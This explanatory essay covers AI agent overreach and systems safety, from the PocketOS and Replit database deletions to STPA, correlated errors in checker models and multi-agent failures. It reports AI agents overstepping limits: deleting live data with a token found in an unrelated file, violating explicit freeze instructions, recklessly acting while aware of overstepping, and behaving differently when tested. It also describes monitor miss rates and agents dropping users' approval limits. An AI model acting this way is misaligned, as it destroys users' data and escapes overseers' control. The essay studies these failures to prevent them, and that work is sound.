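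OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, Sol's successor, stayed within its authorised scope more reliably than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, which include unauthorised destructive actions. In another test, OpenAI gave the models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they would go beyond the authorised target. Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

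That is a large improvement on one test, but OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

Anthropic's models show a similar mixture. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 took fewer risky actions on its own initiative than Sonnet 4.6, which did badly on some of the benchmarks. But Anthropic reports that its stronger Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internals indicate it is aware of overstepping. If so, clearer instructions may not help, and the harm involves misbehaviour by the model.

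### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in detail in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an access token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.

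Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system accepted the agent's command without requiring confirmation. The volume contained the live database and backups, and the command deleted everything within nine seconds.

The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping clients reconstruct the missing records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete, so the main damage was days of disruption.

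When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced its earlier behaviour. If the explanation is right, the incident involved both of Anthropic's categories, because the agent was overeager in using a token it happened to find and mistaken about what the deletion would affect.

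Ji and colleagues present the incident as a case of underspecification, because the user meant the work to stay in staging and the instruction did not enforce this. But according to Crane, the agent also had written rules, one of which prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that manages branches, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally apply, but a sensible employee would have understood that it also ruled out something much worse. Crane's evidence does not show whether the agent failed to make that inference or made it and deleted the volume anyway.

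Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gave full access. Railway replies, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens were available, but the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. On either account, a token meant for web addresses could delete a company's database, and its owner did not know this.

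### When an agent should ask first

An agent that is unsure what it may do can act on its best guess or ask the user. It should ask when the chance that the guess is wrong, multiplied by the loss a wrong guess would cause, exceeds the burden of asking.

Suppose an agent is about to delete some old branches, and there is a 5 per cent chance that one of them contains work somebody needs, which would take 600 minutes to redo. The expected loss is 30 minutes, so if a question takes two minutes of the user's time, the agent should ask. It should skip the question only if it is more than about 99.7 per cent sure that nobody needs the work. If the agent instead wants to delete a temporary file, with a 1 per cent chance of causing ten minutes' work, the expected loss is six seconds, so it should delete the file without asking.

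The agents in UnderSpecBench followed only half of this rule, asking more often when the target was unclear, which raises *p*, but not when a mistake would do more damage, which raises *L*. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, such as which branch the user means, while a dangerous command with a plausible target doesn't.

The rule also depends on the user reading the question and catching the error. If the user catches only a fraction *q* of wrong guesses, asking is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent late in one. At those rates, asking about the branches would save an average of 5.1 minutes early in a session and 1.5 minutes late in one, so the two-minute interruption would be worthwhile only early on.

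Each unnecessary question can therefore make the necessary ones less useful. In an invented example, an agent faces 100 uncertain choices in a working day. Two of them each have a 10 per cent chance of causing 500 minutes of extra work, and the other 98 each have a 1 per cent chance of causing 20 minutes. Each question takes one minute. If the agent asks only about the two serious choices, the user pays attention and catches 90 per cent of the errors, compared with 20 per cent if it asks about all 100.

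| What the agent does | Time spent on questions | Expected time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 minutes | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Asks about the two serious choices | 2 minutes | 30 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Asks about all 100 choices | 100 minutes | 96 minutes | 196 minutes |

In this example, asking about everything is worse than never asking, while asking about two choices prevents most of the loss. Wording also matters. A user can easily say yes to "May I run this command?" without thinking, but has to choose when asked "Do you mean the branches on your computer or the ones on the server?"

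An agent can sometimes avoid having to ask the user by checking a fact itself. Before deleting a branch, for example, it could find out who last worked on it and whether the main program already includes the changes. This takes none of the user's time and makes a wrong guess less likely.

The hardest cases are those in which the agent's estimates are wrong. If an agent wrongly believes that a volume contains only test data, it will estimate the loss at close to zero and proceed without asking. The rule cannot correct that belief. It is safer for the agent to assume that an irreversible action affects something valuable until it has verified otherwise.

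### Clearer instructions and better training

The easiest remedy is for users to give more specific instructions. Ji and colleagues advise them to name the exact target, since agents handle a vague description of the action better than a vague target. But even when the instruction named the target precisely, about a third of the runs in which agents acted did not end safely. Users also cannot warn an agent about dangers they do not know about. Crane could not have told the agent not to use a token to delete data without knowing that the token allowed it.

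Agents sometimes ignore clear limits as well. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted live data about more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), the user said this happened during a freeze on code changes, and the agent acknowledged in its messages that it had violated explicit instructions. More detailed instructions would probably not have prevented the deletion.

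Developers can also train agents to infer limits that users don't state. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user was editing files at the same time. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model scored 0.88 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for the previous model, as reproduced by OwnYourAI.

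This is good evidence that training can reduce a known kind of overreach, but weaker evidence about new situations. The later increase with GPT-5.6 shows that progress can reverse. Ji and colleagues propose rewarding agents for asking when the target or scope is unclear and for acting when it is clear. Both are necessary because an agent rewarded only for caution would learn to ask about everything.

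### Automatic checks, narrow permissions and undo

A second model can also review risky actions before they take effect. Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This is the opposite of the assumption OpenAI observed in Sol. When the check blocks an action, it prompts the agent to look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, it stops the agent and brings in the user.

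In Anthropic's tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 per cent of 52 real overeager ones. With so few overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the work. The check uses a second model, which must interpret the same vague request as the agent and can misread it in the same way.

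A stricter check would catch more overeager actions. The first stage of Anthropic's system, used alone, missed only 6.6 per cent of them, but it also blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary actions. At that rate, it would interrupt the ordinary work of an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day many times daily.

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do, however it interprets its task. If the token at PocketOS had allowed changes only to web addresses, the agent could not have used it to delete the database. Crane likewise argues that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems the model connects to have to enforce the limits.

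Anthropic says that isolating an agent from the rest of a computer is safe but takes a lot of maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Users in a hurry may grant broad access to avoid this work. Permissions are also too coarse to prevent some mistakes. For example, an agent whose task requires permission to delete old branches can still delete the wrong ones.

The best protection against those mistakes is to make actions reversible. At the time of the PocketOS incident, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command directly did not. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to programs. In the rule for asking, this reduces *L* from the loss of a database to a short interruption, so the agent can safely act on more of its guesses without asking.

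An undo period helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and it cannot reverse every kind of harm. Another agent in Anthropic's log tried to share a script by uploading it to an outside website. If the script had been confidential, deleting the upload would not have removed any copies that other people had made. Agents therefore need stricter permissions for publishing or sending information than for deleting files that a backup can restore.

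## Systems that fail although each part works

Railway's servers worked correctly when they deleted PocketOS's database. The damage came from a combination of the agent's wrong guess, a token with overly broad permissions, and backups stored with the live data. Engineers have studied such combinations for decades in power stations, aircraft and spacecraft. Their work helps explain why a system made of reliable parts can still be unsafe, and why similar failures now occur in systems that combine several language models.

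### Perrow's system accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the best-known theory of these accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In what he called a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody expected. Each failure may be minor, such as a stuck valve or a misleading light.

Perrow thought that systems are prone to such accidents when they have complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot easily see or predict. Coupling is tight when each step follows quickly from the last, which leaves people little time to notice a problem and stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a mistake in one department rarely spreads before someone can correct it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant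 has both properties, and Perrow concluded that serious accidents there are "normal", meaning they will happen sooner or later even if they are rare.

PocketOS had both properties on a small scale, since the token had a permission its owner did not know about and the deletion took only seconds. Railway later added an undo period for deletions made by programs, which loosened the coupling without making any part more reliable.

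Perrow also warned that safety devices add interactions of their own. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft whose battery maker expected cells to release gas once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke after such a malfunction, but the malfunction also cut off power to that system.

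### Safety as a problem of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further than Perrow and argues that an accident can happen when nothing has failed. One of her examples comes from the car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The company's cars met that condition when they were parked on a moving ferry, so they could not drive off in port, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

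Traditional safety analysis would have trouble finding this problem. It divides a system into parts, estimates how often each part fails, and combines the results. This works if the parts behave the same together as alone and do not affect one another through feedback loops. The anti-theft device would have passed any reliability test because it did what its makers intended.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or an organisation, keeps a process within safe limits by giving it commands and receiving feedback about the results. For example, every airline might have a sensible reason to land in Chicago at five o'clock. Air traffic controllers keep the planes apart, which no airline could do by improving its own schedule.

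A controller chooses its commands using a process model, which represents the process it controls. If the process model is wrong, the controller can give a disastrous command even when it follows its instructions perfectly.

### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander as it approached the surface of Mars in December 1999. The spacecraft was supposed to slow down with a parachute and then with descent engines, which its software had to switch off on landing. Sensors in the legs were designed to detect contact with the ground, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs shook while unfolding in mid-air. Investigators think that the software began using the sensor data 40 metres above the surface, treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the lander would then have hit the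 ground at 22 metres per second (about 50 miles per hour).

The project's engineers knew that the sensors produced false signals. Leveson and Thomas write that the software requirements did not mention this, so the mission was lost even though the software met its specification. Dr. Dobb's reports instead that the software was required to ignore false signals, but the requirement did not describe the ones from the legs. In both accounts, the programmers lacked information that others on the project had.

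Before launch, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, ran a full-scale test of the landing gear that should have revealed the problem, but a design error had left the sensors wrongly wired, so no false signals appeared. Spaceflight Now reports that the company then corrected the wiring without repeating the test.

The lander sent no data during its descent, so the explanation is probable but not certain. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the review board found compelling evidence for an early shutdown but could not rule out other causes.

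Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps, and the lander provides a simple example of each:

1. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, which conditions could lead to them, and which limits the system must respect. For the lander, the loss is the mission, the dangerous condition is falling too fast, and the limit is that the engines must run until the lander is on the ground.
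2. They draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The lander's computer commands the engines, and the leg sensors provide feedback.
3. They go through the commands and ask when each would be dangerous. Switching off the engines is correct on the ground but disastrous in the air.
4. They look for reasons why the controller might give the dangerous command anyway. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces this one to the vibration of the legs, which produces a false signal and so a false picture of where the lander is.

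The steps can also describe an AI agent. The agent at PocketOS apparently gave a dangerous command because it was wrong about the volume, and nothing in the loop corrected the error first.

STPA is much easier to apply to a known accident than to a new system. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, so their verdict needs outside confirmation. Li and colleagues used its first two steps to analyze generative AI incidents but did not test whether STPA would have prevented any of them.

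### The arithmetic of chains and double checks

Even when steps fail independently, a long chain of them is less reliable than any single step. If an AI system handles an insurance claim in five steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time, and all five have to succeed, the whole process succeeds about 95 per cent of the time (0.99⁵). With 20 steps the figure is 82 per cent, and with 100 steps it is 37 per cent. For a five-step process to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.8 per cent of the time.

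Organisations often add a second check to catch errors that the first one misses. If each check misses 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, only 1 per cent of errors get past both. But if the checks share a blind spot and miss the same errors, 10 per cent still get through, as many as with one check.

Most real pairs of checks fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of errors that both checks miss. When each check misses the same share *p*, the formula becomes:

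*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The correlation *ρ* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

| Correlation between the two checks | Share of errors that both miss | Out of 1,000 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | about 33 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

In a chain, where every step must succeed, correlated failures have the opposite effect and raise the overall success rate. If the five steps of the insurance claim always failed on the same cases, the whole process would succeed 99 per cent of the time instead of 95. So shared weaknesses matter most where a designer relies on one part to catch another's mistakes.

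These calculations measure how often parts fail. They don't cover the ferry or, on Leveson and Thomas's account, the lander's software, because the parts in both cases did what their specifications required.

### Shared errors between language models

Developers increasingly use one language model to check another, so it matters whether different models make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether statements were true. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.25, which corresponds to the middle row of the table above. At that correlation, a second model catches about two-thirds of the errors the first one misses, but it lets through more than three times as many as it would if the two models' errors were independent.

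Choosing a checker from a different company did little to reduce shared errors in a test by Gorbett and colleagues, who used probes that read the models' internal computations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another kind of probe it rose slightly. The checker's accuracy mattered more than its maker. The models in this experiment judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's writing.

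Adding models to a panel of judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli calculated that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member.

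The correct answer in that experiment was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed about many of the pairs, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Mathematics has clearer answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition problems to 67 models, including some of the strongest available in mid-2026, and every model failed on the same 17. That is 5.2 per cent of the problems, about two and a half times what one would expect from the correlations between pairs of models. With so few problems, a handful of mistakes in the answer key could change the result considerably. But if the figure is right, no method of voting or choosing among the 67 answers could have scored above 94.8 per cent.

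Better models may share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with one-third by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are tempting to people as well.

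More accurate models can make a pair of checks safer overall even if their errors are more correlated. In an invented example, two older models each miss 10 per cent of errors, with a correlation of 0.25 between their misses, and two newer models each miss 1 per cent, with a correlation of 0.5. The older pair lets through 3.25 per cent of errors and the newer pair about 0.5 per cent. However, the second check catches about two-thirds of the first one's misses in the older pair and only about half in the newer pair. Developers who assume independence would expect the newer pair to let through 0.01 per cent of errors, about one-fiftieth of the actual rate.

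### The crash in Tempe

The Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe used as an example of bad incentives also shows how separate design choices can combine. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and adopted its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

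The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system first classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. According to Smart Cities Dive, it therefore could not predict her path, and it recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the situation was beyond what Uber had designed the automatic braking to handle.

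Uber relied on the human operator to step in. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* reports from the investigation that the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking and a function that detects an inattentive driver, but Uber's setup disabled both whenever the computer was driving.

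Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one five months earlier, and that the test programme had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff. Uber officials said they had disabled the Volvo's braking because it was incompatible with their own system. That reason is more ordinary than the one Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, the fear of looking worse than competitors, but both could have played a part.

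Each choice relied on something else to prevent a crash. Software that handles jaywalkers badly is less dangerous with an alert operator, and having only one operator is less risky in a car that can brake for itself. Uber told investigators that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The Tempe crash fits Perrow's theory better than Leveson's examples of accidents without a failure, because at least two parts performed badly. The software never correctly identified the pedestrian, and the operator was not watching the road. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company. Yet Uber's design depended on the operator noticing when the software needed help, and the earlier experiments on human review suggest that a lone person watching a system that rarely needs help will often miss the moment when it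 does.

### Data cascades

Errors can also build up long before a system is in use. Sambasivan and colleagues, in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), interviewed 53 people who built AI for high-stakes fields such as health and farming in India, the United States and parts of Africa. Of those interviewed, 92 per cent had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a problem in the data causes growing damage at later stages.

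A cascade often starts with a reasonable division of labour. Suppose health workers photograph samples in busy clinics, a contractor removes the blurred pictures, and engineers train a model on the rest. The contractor has improved the data by the usual standard, and the model does well in tests. But the model was trained without blurred pictures, so it may fail in the clinics that took them. The engineers may not find out for a long time, because their tests use the same clean data.

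Sambasivan and colleagues attributed cascades partly to incentives, since work on models brings more recognition than work on data. Their interviews show that experienced developers regard the problem as common. They don't show what share of projects it damages, because the 92 per cent figure is a share of people, many of whom had worked on several projects.

### Failures in teams of agents

Developers now build systems in which several AI agents divide up a task. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that these systems can fail differently from the individual agents in them, because interaction between agents makes some familiar failures more common and creates new ones.

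The best-known study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). It introduces the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which has 14 types of failure in three groups, and applies it to 1,642 runs of seven agent systems.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | about 44% | An agent repeats finished steps or does not recognise when to stop |
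| Coordination between agents | about 32% | An agent ignores another's input or does not ask for missing information |
| Checking the result | about 24% | The team stops too early or approves a wrong answer |

Cemri and colleagues call the second group "inter-agent misalignment", but they mean only that the agents' work does not fit together.

The shares don't show how often teams fail, only how their failures divide up, and a language model did the labelling. The "system design" group also includes some failures of individual parts, such as agents that disobey their task description. Cemri and colleagues improved success by up to 15.6 per cent by reorganising a team while keeping the same model, which is better evidence that design matters. These systems used models that are now old, so newer systems may fail less often or in different proportions.

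More recent models still accept one another's statements too easily. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with agents based on models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files that the others could not see. The study found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one example, an agent wrongly reported that it could not retrieve web pages, and the rest of the team stopped trying.

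Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a team is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the system forces a check. A team that works in a chain may be even less reliable than that, because five members who are each right 99 per cent of the time can produce a team that is right 95 per cent of the time.

An error can also gain credibility as it passes from one agent to the next. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability, and the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Having agents criticise one another does not reliably fix this. In another case from the same paper, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

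A good final result can hide such problems. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, two agents settled a dispute over a service contract. Their matching agreement for $24,000 passed all ten outcome checks, even though the supplier's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the fault.

### How a user's limit disappears

Shekkizhar and colleagues also found that when agents passed on part of a task, they frequently dropped, narrowed or widened the user's price ceilings and approval requirements. This led to actions the user had not authorised. The study gives no rates, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use.

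In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to book a hotel in Lyon for at most 150 euros a night, and to check with her before paying. The agent gets a list of hotels under 150 euros from a second agent, then instructs a third to book the first hotel on the list with an available room. By then, the
price of that room has risen to 210 euros. The third agent books it and pays, because the first agent didn't pass on the price limit or the need for approval.

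The second and third agents did what they were told. The first left something out of its instruction, but the instruction would have seemed complete to anyone who assumed the prices on the list were still correct. The advice to write more specific instructions would not have helped the user, because she had stated both limits clearly and never saw the first agent's underspecified instruction.

Longer chains make the loss more likely. If each handover preserves a limit 95 per cent of the time, three handovers preserve it about 86 per cent of the time. Sending the user's original words with every subtask would help, though each agent would still have to interpret them. A payment card that refuses charges above the limit would work even if every agent had lost track of the limit.

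### Is the design a faulty part?

One could object that each of these systems did have a faulty part, its overall design. Thomas Young, who chaired a review of the lander's loss, blamed "inadequate software design and systems tests". NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) records that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for proof that the software could withstand brief false signals. Even Leveson and Thomas attribute their examples to flawed system designs.

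The objection is right about most of these cases. One engineer could have saved the lander by adding a sentence to the requirements, and Uber could have kept a second operator in the car. Such accidents are therefore not structural risks under DeepMind's definition, and the fact that every part worked does little to excuse the people who put the parts together.

But the objection does not justify testing parts one at a time, because a flaw in how the parts fit together does not show up when engineers test a sensor or a model alone. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that for AI agents, too, checks on each component cannot replace checks on the whole system. A company that trains a model cannot run such checks on every product that others build with it. The Collective Intelligence Project's opinion piece *The AI Safety Paradox* adds that a model's reputation for safety may encourage developers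 to leave out other protections. It offers no data, but the concern is plausible, since Uber also removed some protections while relying on others.

It can also be too easy to call a design faulty, because after any accident someone can describe a design that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether a competent analyst could have found the flaw beforehand with the information available. The lander's design was clearly faulty by this test, because engineers on the project already knew about the false signals. It is less obvious that anyone should have foreseen what a rental company's anti-theft device would do on a ferry.

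The ferry case also had no overall designer. One company chose the device, another organisation ran the boats, and neither was responsible for the combination. The same is true when agents working for different companies negotiate or exchange data. If the fault is in the overall design, nobody in particular created it and nobody is responsible for fixing it.

Perrow doubted that analysts can foresee every dangerous interaction in a complex, tightly coupled system, and thought that society should abandon some of these systems. Leveson believes that better analysis and control can make such systems acceptably safe. Cemri and colleagues improved results by reorganising a team of agents, which supports her view, but many of the runs still failed. Someone who deploys agents can draw on both views by using a method such as STPA to look for dangerous combinations and delaying irreversible actions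 in case the analysis misses some.

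## Whether such harms can become catastrophic

Mars Polar Lander, the Tempe crash and the PocketOS deletion were serious failures, but none threatened a whole society. Google DeepMind's researchers consider AI mistakes much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause harm on that scale. Other researchers worry more about damage that builds up from many uses of AI that each seem acceptable than about one enormous accident.

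"Catastrophic" has no fixed meaning in this debate. Shah and colleagues mean harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, but give no number. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, count more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. The philosopher Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, is concerned with something worse, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship. A financial crisis could easily cause more than $100 billion in losses without coming close to destroying that potential.

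### DeepMind's case for leaving mistakes aside

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their research plan for the following reasons:

1. When an AI system makes a mistake, there is no adversary.
2. Where there is no adversary, standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk.
3. These practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely.
4. They should work about as well for AI mistakes as for human ones.
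5. Severe harm from AI mistakes is therefore much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and suitable precautions can reduce it further.

The first premise matters because an adversary searches for weaknesses, as a burglar tries every window of a house. Safeguards against harms with no adversary, such as a roof that keeps out rain, don't have to withstand that kind of search.

The researchers recommend four precautions against mistakes. For an AI that runs a power grid, they might work like this:

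- **Better capabilities.** A more capable system might work out from other data that a transmission line is worn.
- **No deployment where the stakes are extreme.** The operator keeps the AI away from controls where one error could black out a country.
- **Shields.** A separate check verifies each action before it takes effect, and blocks any command that would overload a line.
- **Staged deployment.** The AI runs one district for some months before it runs a region.

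They set structural risks aside for a different reason. They say that each one often needs its own solution, and that many need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. They do not call these risks unlikely, and they expect some of their technical work to help. For instance, if developers can train a model towards any chosen target, governments can require them to meet standards that are hard to write down precisely. Someone could accept all of this and still think structural risks are the most dangerous of the four areas.

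### When nobody is trying to cause harm

The first premise is true of the AI and its user, but other people may still be hostile. In financial markets, traders profit from the errors of other traders' programs. In war, the enemy looks for errors in the other side's systems. Suppose an air defence system mistakes one unusual radar pattern for a civilian aircraft. In peacetime the pattern might appear once in ten years, but an opponent who discovers the error will produce the pattern as often as they can. Peacetime tests would then greatly underestimate the error rate.

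The second premise depends on engineers knowing what to test. Electricity companies had decades of experience with safety engineering by August 2003, when an alarm system at an Ohio utility failed and its operators did not notice. They did not realise that power lines were going out of service, and the failures spread, with no attacker involved, until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. But most had electricity again within a few days, so the blackout also supports DeepMind's view that accidents rarely reach the highest level of harm.

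### The record of human mistakes

Shah and colleagues concede that their very high threshold for "severe" harm partly explains why such harm rarely results from human mistakes. The 1984 Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people, would probably fall below that threshold.

Luck also played a part. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Pathogens are another example. Bales notes that they have leaked even from highly secure laboratories.

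A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems when the event in question is rare. The world has gone about 80 years without an accidental nuclear war. If the chance had been 3.7 per cent in every one of those years, the world would still have had a one-in-20 chance of getting through all 80. The record therefore rules out a very high annual risk, but not one that most people would find alarming. (Experts also know how the weapons and their safeguards work, so they have more to go on than this calculation does.)

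Shah and colleagues say that nobody can wait to observe severe AI harms before deciding how to prevent them. This is a sensible reason for precaution, but it weakens their third premise as a guide to AI, because the safety engineering practices they rely on owe much of their success in fields such as aviation to learning from accidents.

### How AI mistakes differ from human ones

The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because AI systems can act faster than people, share the same faults and change often.

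Speed matters because people often catch errors when they have time to think again. *TASRA*, a 2023 paper by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, describes the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes. People reversed the damage, but the paper warns that this may not always be possible.

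The flash crash is better evidence than a scenario because it happened, but it is not a clear case of harm without a malicious user. The trader Navinder Sarao later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that US prosecutors linked to the crash, although researchers dispute how much he contributed. An automatic five-second pause on a futures exchange helped stop the fall, which shows that machines acting too fast for human review can have equally fast safeguards. A military commander with minutes to decide whether an attack is real has no such pause. Petrov would have had no chance to doubt the alarm if a program had responded to it within seconds.

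People tend to make different mistakes at different times, while every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Bales argues that AI could therefore make fewer errors than people and still cause larger accidents. In an invented example, 1,000 hospitals run separate computer systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. They then switch to one shared system that is half as likely to fail, but whose failures affect all of them.

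| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given hospital's system fails in a year | 1% | 0.5% |
| Average number of hospitals affected per year | 10 | 5 |
| What usually happens | About 10 hospitals fail at different times | No hospital fails |
| Chance in a year that all 1,000 fail together | Practically zero | 1 in 200 |

The shared system is better on average but worse in the extreme case, because all ten hospitals can fail together. If they failed at different times, neighbouring hospitals could take their patients, but in a simultaneous failure none of them can.

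Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a single faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike had released the update to everyone at once. It later adopted staged releases, one of DeepMind's four precautions, which would have limited the damage.

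Frequent model changes make testing harder. Suppose a grid operator wants to be 95 per cent confident that an AI makes a dangerous decision less than once in 100,000. The operator needs about 300,000 test decisions without a failure, which takes 300 days at 1,000 a day. If the provider replaces the model every six months, and the new model might behave differently, the operator will never finish testing. Simulation would be much faster, but a simulated grid contains only what its designers thought to include. It would leave out the worn line in DeepMind's example, which is dangerous because nobody recorded it.

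Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up AI research until people have very little time to notice and respond to new problems. They also assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers gradually add computing power and research effort, which would let researchers test their methods at each stage. But under this assumption, any number of stages could still pass in a year.

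### Why DeepMind's ranking may still be right

A defender could first point out that the conclusion is only that misuse and misalignment are more likely than mistakes to do severe harm, not that mistakes can't do it. A terrorist who wants to kill a million people will keep trying different methods, while a faulty grid controller has no tendency toward the worst possible error. Most errors do limited damage, and people notice many of them and fix the cause.

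AI systems are also easier to test than people in some ways. An engineer can run the same model through a million simulated emergencies, far more than any human operator could complete. When the engineer corrects a fault, every copy improves, whereas a hospital that wants to eliminate a bad habit among its doctors has to retrain them one by one.

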